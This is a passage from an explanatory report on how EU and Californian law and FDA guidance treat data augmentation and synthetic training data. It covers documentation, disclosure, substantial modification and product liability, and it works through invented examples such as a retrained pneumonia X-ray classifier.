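Changing any example changes $R$. To prove that the third example belongs to the set, the developer supplies $h_3$, $h_4$ and $H(h_1,h_2)$, and the checker recalculates $R$. Each doubling of the data adds one fingerprint to the proof, so proving that one example belongs to a set of a million takes about 20.

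In their own tests, Akgül and colleagues needed 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to produce the proof for one training step. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 47 to 87 hours. Checking the final certificate took less than 0.2 seconds. The system also simplifies some of the model's arithmetic, which raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

It covers only LoRA and similar fine-tuning methods. It would not work for a road-sign classifier trained from scratch, and it can't show how the public starting model was trained. The commitment must also include the augmentation code and seeds. If it covered only the original photographs, the developer could change the alterations without invalidating it.

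A proof can be valid even if the developer commits to bad data, such as 4,000 snow pictures with 3% wrong labels, or number sequences from a teacher model biased toward owls. To find such faults, someone has to inspect the data, find out where they came from, and test the model on each class.

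## What does the law require developers to document and disclose?

Developers have to document much more than they have to publish. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must already describe their training data to regulators on request, and developers of high-risk systems will have to do so from December 2027 at the earliest. The binding EU provisions discussed here don't mention augmentation, so whether they cover it depends mostly on interpretation. The public may learn nothing about ordinary alterations to images or text.

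The EU AI Act places duties to document and disclose on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act bans some systems and, among those it allows, sets the strictest duties for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems, have separate duties. California's AB 2013 covers generative AI.

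| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | From when | Does it reach augmentation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10: data quality | Providers of high-risk systems | Regulators can check it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Probably, as data preparation |
| Annex IV: technical documentation | The same | National authorities and assessment bodies | The same | Very probably, as a training technique |
| Article 13: instructions for use | The same | Organisations that use the system | The same | Its effects, but rarely the policy |
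| Article 15: accuracy and robustness | The same | Regulators can check it | The same | Only its results |
| Annex XI: model documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 | Yes, in the official form |
| Annex XII: information for developers | The same | Developers who build on the model | 2 August 2025 | Yes, in the official form |
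| Public training summary | The same | Everyone | 2 August 2025 | Mainly data that another AI model produced |
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Everyone | 1 January 2026 | Yes, but only in outline |

### Dates for high-risk systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what they do, in areas such as biometrics, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. The law firm White & Case advises in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay gives businesses more time but does not materially reduce the work.

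The later date would apply to the brain-scan model, whose developers expanded 60 cases to 360, if a company sold it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. These articles would not apply directly to the road-sign classifier, because cars are among the products that have their own approval rules.

A system already on the EU market before these duties apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later units of the same model. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without documenting its augmentation under these rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

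### Article 10 and the meaning of "enrichment"

Article 10 sets rules for training, validation and test data. The amended text, online as the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to manage data-preparation operations "such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation", a list that does not include augmentation.

The words "such as" mean the list is not complete. Rotating scans and paraphrasing reviews both prepare data for training, so a regulator could reasonably treat them as data preparation. Providers must also cover "relevant design choices", a phrase broad enough to include an augmentation policy.

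The word "enrichment" in Article 10 may not cover every kind of data augmentation. The Commission's template for general-purpose models uses "enrich" to mean adding information to data, such as AI-written descriptions of images. If the word has the same meaning in Article 10, it covers a new caption for a photograph but not a rotated copy. However, the template is a separate document about a different kind of model, so it can't settle what the word means in Article 10.

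Article 10 also applies to "data sets", and alterations made during training never become part of a stored data set. The 300 stored copies of brain scans are clearly training data. But when scans are altered anew at each training step, a provider could argue that the data set consists only of the 60 originals. Afdideh and colleagues propose treating the augmentation policy as part of the data specification. That would close this gap, but their proposal doesn't bind a court.

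If Article 10 does cover augmentation, providers must state their assumptions about what the data represent, assess whether the data are suitable, look for harmful biases and take measures against them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people and places where the system will operate, and "to the best extent possible" complete and free of errors.

Some useful augmentations are hard to reconcile with the rule on errors. For example, randomly deleting words can improve a language model even though it sometimes makes a label wrong. The phrase "to the best extent possible" leaves room for this, but a provider who relies on it would need to know roughly how many labels the method makes wrong and why a safer method would not work as well.

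It is also unclear how far generated data can make a data set representative. Article 10 allows a combination of data sets to meet the standard, so a provider with few photographs of older women could add generated ones. But in the experiments on celebrity faces, ConfiG images helped the worst group much more than Diff-II images did, and counting the generated faces would not have revealed the difference. A regulator would have to see tests on real people from the underrepresented groups.

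Article 4a of the amended Act lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. Providers must record why they needed the sensitive data. One possible reason is that testing a model on generated faces can miss its mistakes, as would have happened if the biased student model had been tested on the Diff-II faces.

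### Annex IV and the technical file

Annex IV lists what a high-risk system's technical documentation must contain. Providers prepare this file, which is not public, for national authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products before sale.

The table applies four items from point 2 of the European Commission's *Annex IV* to the brain-scan model. The last column is an interpretation.

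| Item | What the provider must describe | What this would mean for the brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Development steps, including the use of outside tools and pretrained systems | Any pretrained network, and the software that altered the scans |
| 2(b) | Key design choices, with reasons, assumptions and trade-offs | Why the developers stretched the scans, and the assumption that real brains vary in similar ways |
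| 2(d) | Training techniques and data sets, including the data's origin, labelling and cleaning | The 60 original cases, the 300 altered copies and any alterations made during training |
| 2(g) | Tests, measures of accuracy and robustness, and possible discriminatory effects | Results on new patients, with dated and signed test reports |

Item 2(d) gives the clearest basis for documenting augmentation. It covers "training methodologies and techniques" as well as data sets, so it applies whether or not the developer stored the altered scans. A provider who described the 60 cases but not the alterations would have described the training technique incompletely.

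How much detail the provider must give is less certain. Item 2(d) applies "where relevant" and calls for a "general description" of the data sets. It does not expressly require the strength of each alteration, the random seeds or the policy versions, though a good voluntary record would include them. It isn't clear that a provider who wrote only "standard image augmentation" would break the rule.

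Item 2(b) covers the trade-offs a provider makes to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements include accuracy and robustness, so a provider who used adversarial training and accepted lower clean accuracy for better protection against attacks would have to record that decision. Point 3 of the annex also requires the provider to document the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, which could reveal a loss that is not visible in the average.

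None of these items expressly requires the provider to train a second model without the augmentation. Regulators could therefore receive a complete description of the augmentation policy and good test results without knowing whether augmentation made the system better or worse for a particular group.

Smaller companies may give the same information in a simplified form, which assessment bodies must accept. The 2026 regulation leaves the form's design to the Commission. If the form has no space for training techniques, many providers will probably not describe their data augmentation.

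A company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help needed to comply. This could cover a purchased image generator or a network that another company pretrained on heavily cropped images. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model, so the rule would not apply to the maintainers of an open-source augmentation library.

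### Robustness, and what users learn

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It doesn't prescribe a method, so providers may use data augmentation but don't have to. It treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A provider would therefore need separate evidence of how a system performs in conditions such as fog and under deliberate attack, as the technical results also suggest.

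The article doesn't specify which corruptions providers should test or what score counts as "appropriate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The lack of a clear standard is a serious problem for augmentation because a model can score well by training on alterations that resemble the test. Annex IV partly addresses this by requiring providers to explain why their performance measures suit the system. A careful provider would mention, for example, that a model tested on blurred images had also been trained on them.

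Harmonised standards, technical documents that providers can follow to show compliance, are supposed to supply the detail. The rules were postponed partly because these standards were late, and White & Case says many of the standards and guidelines are still in development. Under Annex IV, providers must list the harmonised standards they followed or, if they followed none, describe their own solutions in detail. Without finished standards, each provider must choose its own robustness tests and defend the choice.

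The Act calls organisations that use a high-risk system "deployers". According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions they receive must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and any known circumstances that could change them. For example, if a hospital's scanner produces blurrier images than those in the tests, staff should be able to learn from the instructions whether the blur could affect the system's accuracy.

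Deployers receive results for specific groups and information about the training data only "when appropriate". A hospital might never learn that its model had trained on 300 altered scans. That may do little harm if the hospital receives good test results for patients like its own. But if augmentation has made the model worse for one group and the provider omits the group results, the people using the system won't be told about the augmentation policy or its effect.

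### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Annexes XI and XII list what providers of general-purpose models must document for regulators and for downstream developers, who build the model into their own systems. The European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the type and origin of the training data and the "curation methodologies", but does not mention augmentation by name.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. Companies that sign this voluntary code agree to complete a standard documentation form that covers both annexes. Under data curation, the form lists "augmentation (e.g. back-translation)" beside cleaning and normalisation. This is the clearest official sign that ordinary augmentation belongs in the documentation, although following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

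The form also determines who sees each answer:

| Subject | Recommended length | AI Office and national authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation, including augmentation | 300 words | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the provider created non-public synthetic data | Tick box | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained data, including models and methods used to generate them | 300 words | Yes | No |
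| Reasons for key choices in training | 200 words | Yes | No |
| Measures against identifiable biases in the data | 200 words | Yes | No |

Downstream developers should receive their part of the form without having to request it. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, receives its part only on request. National authorities must also request theirs, and do so through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Recipients must keep the information confidential. Providers must update the form when relevant information changes and keep old versions for ten years after releasing the model.

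Under this division, a downstream developer could learn that the provider used back-translation and created synthetic data, but not which model generated the data or how. These details matter because the risk of subliminal learning depends heavily on whether the generating model and the model trained on its data share a starting point. A developer who considers these details necessary for understanding the model's limitations can request more information. Signatories must normally answer within 14 days, subject to protections for trade secrets.

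Three hundred words is also very little space to describe a large model's data cleaning, filtering and every kind of augmentation for text, images, audio and video. A provider could truthfully report "random crops and paraphrasing" and still leave out the few hundred safety examples that changed how the model refuses requests.

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from this documentation if they meet its conditions and the model does not pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish a training summary.

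### Do ordinary alterations appear in the public summary?

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty began on 2 August 2025, and for models released before then, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

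Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its section on synthetic data covers data that the provider created, or commissioned, to train a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The main examples are distillation, in which a model learns to copy another model's answers, and training on feedback from an AI. The section excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data. Under another part of the template, filtered or pre-processed data from an existing collection does not count as a new data set.

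The table applies this wording to several kinds of training data. Apart from AI-written captions, which the template mentions, the answers are interpretations.

| Training data | Did another AI model produce them? | Would they appear as synthetic data? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated, cropped or noisy photographs | No | No |
| Pairs of photographs blended by mixup | No | No |
| Reviews with randomly deleted words | No | No |
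| Attacked images from adversarial training | No, the computer makes them against the model in training | Probably not |
| AI-written captions for existing photographs | Yes | No, because they enrich existing data |
| Back-translated reviews | Usually | Unclear |
| Dogs in snow drawn by a diffusion model | Yes | Yes |
| A teacher model's answers or number sequences | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary transformations fall outside the synthetic-data section because a fixed rule produces them and they look like pre-processing of existing data. A provider could therefore train a model almost entirely on altered photographs and truthfully answer "no" to the question about synthetic data.

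Back-translation is harder to classify. A translation model writes the new sentence and the main model trains directly on it, so it fits the basic definition. But the template excludes some uses of AI to "enrich or modify a dataset", and the Code's form treats back-translation as data curation. A provider could reasonably argue for either classification. Photographs repainted by a style-transfer network are also hard to classify, because they are outputs of another neural network but still show the original scene.

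Even when the summary must cover generated data, the provider can leave out important information about how the data were produced. It must name any general-purpose model on the market that produced them and give some information about any other models used. It does not have to publish the instructions given to the generator or the rule used to filter its output. In the owl experiment, readers of such a summary could have learned which teacher model generated the number sequences, but not that someone had prompted it to favor owls.

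If a data set is already public, providers report its generated content outside the "synthetic data" section, so a reader who looks only in that section may miss some of it.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is an example of such a disclosure. It covers Apertus 1.5, a family of open models released in July 2026 and trained on 17 trillion tokens of text as well as images and audio. In the synthetic-data section, the institute answers "yes" but does not name the model that generated the data. Its list of public data sets includes a billion-scale collection of images with rewritten captions.

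The institute mentions image processing only briefly, where it describes removing illegal content. It removed duplicates, converted the images to appropriate formats and dimensions, and used "other common preprocessing practices". It doesn't say whether these included random crops or colour changes.

The institute also promises to release all its code for preparing the training data, although it had not yet released part of the code for version 1.5 when it published the summary. Outsiders could eventually learn much more about the alterations from that code than from the mandatory form. The institute used an optional box to describe a technique that reduces memorisation by leaving about one token in 50 out of the training loss. A provider willing to disclose its augmentation policy could use the same box.

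### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. They must state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data sets, and why. They must also state whether they used synthetic data generation, and may add what it was for.

AB 2013 probably covers ordinary augmentation more directly than the EU template does, because its term "modified" describes rotations and paraphrases better than anything in the template. But it applies only to generative systems, which leaves out road-sign classifiers and most medical image models. A developer might also satisfy it with a vague sentence such as "we modified the data to improve the model's reliability". The OpenAI statement that Orr describes is similarly vague about synthetic data.

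The AI company xAI sued California at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law would violate its freedom of speech, leave it unsure what to disclose and force it to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

### Secrecy, cost and vagueness

The case for disclosure is strongest when developers build on a network that someone else trained with augmentation, as in Balestriero and colleagues' experiment with pretrained networks. Developers who knew that the network had trained on strong crops would have a reason to test for lost accuracy in particular classes, which they would not have if they knew only which photographs it had trained on.

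The Commission wants the public summary to help copyright holders and people whose personal data appear in the training set, as well as researchers, competitors and developers who need to judge how diverse the data are. Most of these people need to know where the content came from, which helps explain why the template covers sources in more detail than alterations. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the Open Data Institute welcomes the Code's questions about annotation and synthetic data, but would also like permanent identifiers for data sets and the names of the organisations that curated and annotated them.

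Trade secrecy is the main objection to publishing more. The Commission designed the template to protect exactly how providers curate data and train models. The objection is weak for much ordinary augmentation, since anyone can read how RandAugment works and a competitor gains little from learning its two settings. It is stronger for a set of instructions and filters for generating data, which may have taken months to develop.

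Secrecy is also a poor reason to withhold the policy from regulators, who have to keep it confidential. Test results for each class and group would often be enough for deployers and downstream developers, because they would show the harm without revealing how the provider trained the model. Article 13 already provides for group results "when appropriate", so the simplest improvement would be to make them a normal part of the instructions.

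Describing data augmentation takes less work than measuring its effect. A developer who kept a record during training can describe the policy in an hour or two. Measuring the effect requires extra training runs for comparison, which providers can afford for a small classifier but not for the largest language models. They could run the comparison on a smaller model, but the best strength of augmentation changes with model size, so the result might not apply to the larger one. The law mostly spares providers this expense by requiring descriptions and test results without a comparison.

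Vague terms such as "appropriate", "where relevant" and "sufficiently representative" leave careful providers unsure whether they have done enough and let careless ones write very little. But more detailed legislation could quickly go out of date. For instance, a rule requiring one fixed augmentation policy per training run would not suit methods that adjust the policy as the model learns. Harmonised standards are easier to revise than the Act, so they are a better place to specify that providers should record the augmentation operations and their strengths, the source of any generated data, and any overlap between those operations and the robustness tests.

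## When must a change in training data be reported, and who answers for harm?

The legal consequences of a change depend mainly on how it affects the finished system and whether the developer planned it in advance. A developer who retrains a high-risk system may therefore need a new legal assessment even if they only altered the existing images more strongly than before. If the retrained system injures someone, new EU rules let that person claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness.

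Suppose a company sells hospitals a classifier that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. The classifier does poorly on images from portable scanners, which are grainier and less evenly exposed, so the company retrains it on the same 200,000 X-rays with stronger random noise and a wider range of brightness. The company then tests both versions on 1,000 patients who have pneumonia. Suppose also that false alarms stay the same.

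| Patients with pneumonia | Number tested | Found by old version | Found by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 300 | 240 (80%) | 270 (90%) |
| Fixed scanner | 700 | 644 (92%) | 644 (92%) |
| All | 1,000 | 884 (88.4%) | 914 (91.4%) |
| Aged over 80, either scanner | 100 | 88 (88%) | 76 (76%) |

The new version finds 30 more cases overall but 12 fewer among patients over 80. Perhaps pneumonia leaves fainter shadows in their X-rays, and training with noise has made the model ignore faint detail.

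### The EU test for substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan it and the change either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or modifies its intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment.

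CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Its *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives an example of a change that can affect compliance: a system is retrained on new data, and its accuracy changes for different subgroups. The X-rays in the invented case are not new, but that should make little difference, because the definition concerns changes to the system. The company couldn't avoid the definition by arguing that alterations made during training were never part of a data set.

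It is less clear how large the effect must be, since the Act sets no numerical limit. CERRE considers it a grey area when an employer regularly retrains a hiring tool on recent applications and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. *Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation in June 2026. CERRE suggests that the guidelines include performance thresholds where feasible.

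In the X-ray example, the number of missed cases among patients over 80 doubles from 12 to 24, a loss large enough that the company would struggle to call the change routine maintenance. The gain on portable scanners doesn't help its argument, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the system is better on average. If the original assessment covered only fixed scanners, selling the new version for portable ones would also modify the intended purpose.

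For a new assessment, CERRE points to the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, which says that manufacturers needn't repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't affect. The company could probably reuse its evidence about the user interface. But retraining can change every parameter in the model, so the company would have to test accuracy again for all patients, not only those over 80.

These AI Act rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the company must follow medical-device law, which has its own guidance on significant software changes. Even after that, the Commission can still limit particular AI Act duties under the European Union's 2026 regulation where product law already gives equivalent protection.

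### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing a planned change in the initial assessment. Article 43(4) expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn after release. The general definition of "substantial modification" also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned, so the same exception should apply when a company retrains a model itself and sends hospitals the update.

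Annex IV sets out what the technical file must say about changes. Under the European Commission's text, item 2(f) requires a detailed description of planned changes and of how the system will continue to comply. The test reports under item 2(g) must cover those changes too, and point 6 requires a description of "relevant changes" over the system's life. For the X-ray classifier, a plan might say:

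- Alterations: noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.10 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), and brightness multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3
- Tests: at least 100 patients with pneumonia in each age group, and at least 300 with images from portable scanners
- Condition for release: the model finds at least 85% of cases in every age group

The company could not release its new version under this plan, because the model finds only 76% of cases among patients over 80. If the condition applied only to the average, the same version would pass with 91.4%. Such a plan therefore protects patients only if it sets limits for the groups that a change might harm.

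CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan saves them work later, but if it permits any "change to data augmentation", an assessor would have almost nothing to check.

A change that stays within its plan can also cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and two others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarms on the ward. The first provider retrains its system on more recent patients, as planned, and its accuracy improves for elderly people. But the scores now have a different distribution, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their providers tested, and the ward alarms could get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

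Records must reflect such updates. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter for data protection officers, describes a hospital whose documents do not mention a diagnostic tool's new model. A regulator might then order safeguards that make no sense for the current version. The chapter adds that in certain cases authorities can obtain a high-risk system's data sets and source code as well as its documents.

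### Change plans at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell a medical device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts for the plan. The last column applies them to the X-ray classifier.

| Part of the plan | What the company describes | X-ray example |
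|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | What may change | Retraining to improve results on portable scanners |
| Methodology | How the company will develop, validate and implement each change | Limits on noise and brightness, test groups, minimum scores and the procedure for updating hospitals |
| Impact assessment | What the changes could do | More cases found on portable scanners, but possible losses where disease is faint |

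If the FDA accepts the plan, the company doesn't have to make a new submission for each change the plan covers. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* stresses that companies must then make the changes exactly as planned. If the plan allowed noise of up to 0.10 and the company used 0.15, the company could no longer rely on the plan, even if every test score had improved.

The FDA's summary of the guidance doesn't mention augmented or synthetic data. Its request for the methodology is broad enough to cover an augmentation policy, but a company might write only "standard augmentation", as it might under Annex IV. A reviewer couldn't tell from that whether the noise would be strong enough to hide disease.

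This worry is realistic, because the audits that Afdideh and colleagues cite found technical details missing from recent FDA submissions as well as older ones.

### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

Under the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model may become its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

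Hacker and Holweg, as Afdideh and colleagues report, object that the amount of computation is a poor proxy for how much a model's behaviour changes. Measuring computation may miss knowledge editing, which alters particular facts a model has learned, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal activations while it runs. Both can change behaviour substantially with negligible computation.

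Fine-tuning on augmented data can do the same. Suppose a developer trained a model on 2 trillion tokens. Because training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, another company could fine-tune the model on about 670 billion tokens before crossing the threshold. In the consistency training by Irpan and colleagues, about 1,330 examples were enough to change which requests Gemini refused. At 1,000 tokens each, those examples would total 1.33 million tokens, about one 500,000th of the threshold.

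The threshold has the advantage that companies can calculate it before they start. A rule based on behaviour would require tests before and after every modification, and a strict version could turn thousands of small companies into providers. CERRE has a similar worry about companies whose staff use a general chatbot to summarise job applications.

A company can also become a provider without reaching the compute threshold. If it turns a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The threshold therefore leaves the largest gap for models that someone has modified using little computation and offers for general use.

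### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act's duties are owed mainly to regulators. An injured person would instead rely on the EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which is due to apply from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the Directive treats software as a product, even when it is supplied as an online service, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

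Suppose the retrained classifier misses pneumonia in an 84-year-old woman, so her treatment starts late and she suffers lasting lung damage. The company can't defend itself by saying that the defect arose after it first sold the product, because Article 11(2) removes that defence when the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control.

The Directive doesn't cover products released before it applies, but according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. A classifier first sold in 2025 and retrained in 2027 could therefore fall under the Directive.

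The court would still have to decide whether the classifier was defective. Under the general test described in Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model that misses 24% of cases in one group doesn't automatically fail this test. The result would depend partly on what the company told hospitals about patients over 80.

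### Evidence and presumptions

The woman doesn't know how the company trained its model, but Article 9 lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), a claimant under Germany's new law must first present facts and evidence that make the claim plausible. The court then orders the company to disclose relevant evidence in its control, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. The company may even have to compile information it already has into a new document.

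In this case, the useful evidence would include both augmentation policies, the test results by age group, and the old version of the model. The results by age are some evidence of causation. The old version missed 12 patients over 80 and the new one missed 24. Even if the new version missed all of the same 12, the old version would have flagged the other 12, which is half of the patients the new one missed. An expert can find out whether the woman is one of the patients only the new version missed by running both versions on her X-ray.

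Testing the finished model can't replace the company's training records, because two models can pass the same tests despite different training. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of a language model. The two versions had learned mutually exclusive answers for 32 cases, but they gave identical outputs on all 80 test inputs. This single example can't show how often that happens.

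Article 10 also helps claimants through rebuttable presumptions, which a court accepts unless the defendant disproves them. If the company disobeys a disclosure order, the court presumes that the product is defective. If technical complexity makes a defect, a causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume them, but the claimant must still show that they are likely.

These rules give developers mixed incentives. The company's table by age group would be damaging evidence, so a cynical developer might prefer not to test groups separately. But without such tests, a developer would have little evidence to rebut a presumption. A company also can't compile a document from information it never kept, so it is uncertain how courts will treat an augmentation policy that nobody recorded.

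A company might also use the development-risk defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release wasn't advanced enough to reveal the defect. That defence would be weak here because researchers reported in 2022 that augmentation can harm particular classes, and a simple comparison by age group would have revealed the problem.

### Dividing responsibility

The table applies the EU rules to four parties. Some of the entries are interpretations.

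| Party | Role in the X-ray case | Under the AI Act | Liability for the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | An archive that sold the labelled X-rays | May owe the provider information and help | Probably not as a manufacturer, because the Directive doesn't treat mere information as a product |
| Model developer | The company that trained, retrained and sold the classifier | Provider | Manufacturer |
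| Modifier | Another firm that retrains the classifier without the company's involvement | Becomes the provider if the modification is substantial | Treated as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies the classifier and puts it back on the market |
| Deployer | The hospital | Must use the system as instructed | Possibly for negligence, under national law |

The company in the example both developed and modified the classifier, so it carries most of the responsibility. If another firm had chosen the stronger noise, that firm would have taken over the provider's role, although the original company would still have to give the new provider essential information about the system. It is less clear how the Directive would treat a hospital that retrained the classifier only for its own patients.

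Deployers can also change a system's behaviour without retraining it. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer uses a setting provided by the vendor to lower the cut-off score for job applicants. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. A hospital that raised the score needed for a pneumonia alarm would miss more cases. The company should state in its instructions which settings it has tested, and the hospital should answer for using any others.

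If the archive that supplied the X-rays reports that 5,000 labels are wrong, the company has to find those X-rays, any stored altered copies, and any images that a generator made from them. In simulated policy changes, Salas found that complete dependency records identified all 40 outdated training items, but removing one link for each of six changes left 6 of the 40 undetected. A separate check of every retained item caught the problem each time. The company should therefore check all its remaining labels instead of trusting its records to be complete.

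### Progress in national law

Each of the 27 member states has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Claimants depend on those national laws because a directive generally governs disputes between private parties only through them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Another twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

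Germany published its law on 27 October. Sweden will probably be late. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, with a vote planned for 25 November.

The same injury may also lead to different results in different countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the development-risk defence, while Germany keeps it. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to obtain a presumption when proof is difficult, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this. A German court can order disclosure from the defendant and from suppliers and other third parties, which could include the archive that sold the X-rays. A&O Shearman notes that third parties may withhold trade secrets, and that their failure to disclose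 does not create a presumption that the product is defective.

Italy has gone further with a separate decree, in force since 30 September 2026. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes its rules for anyone harmed by an AI system, which include disclosure of evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer. The decree also makes it a crime to unlawfully alter a high-risk system in a way that endangers life or safety.

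Claims that a hospital or other deployer was careless still depend mostly on national law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind a system. In October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers remain divided over whether to bring such rules back.
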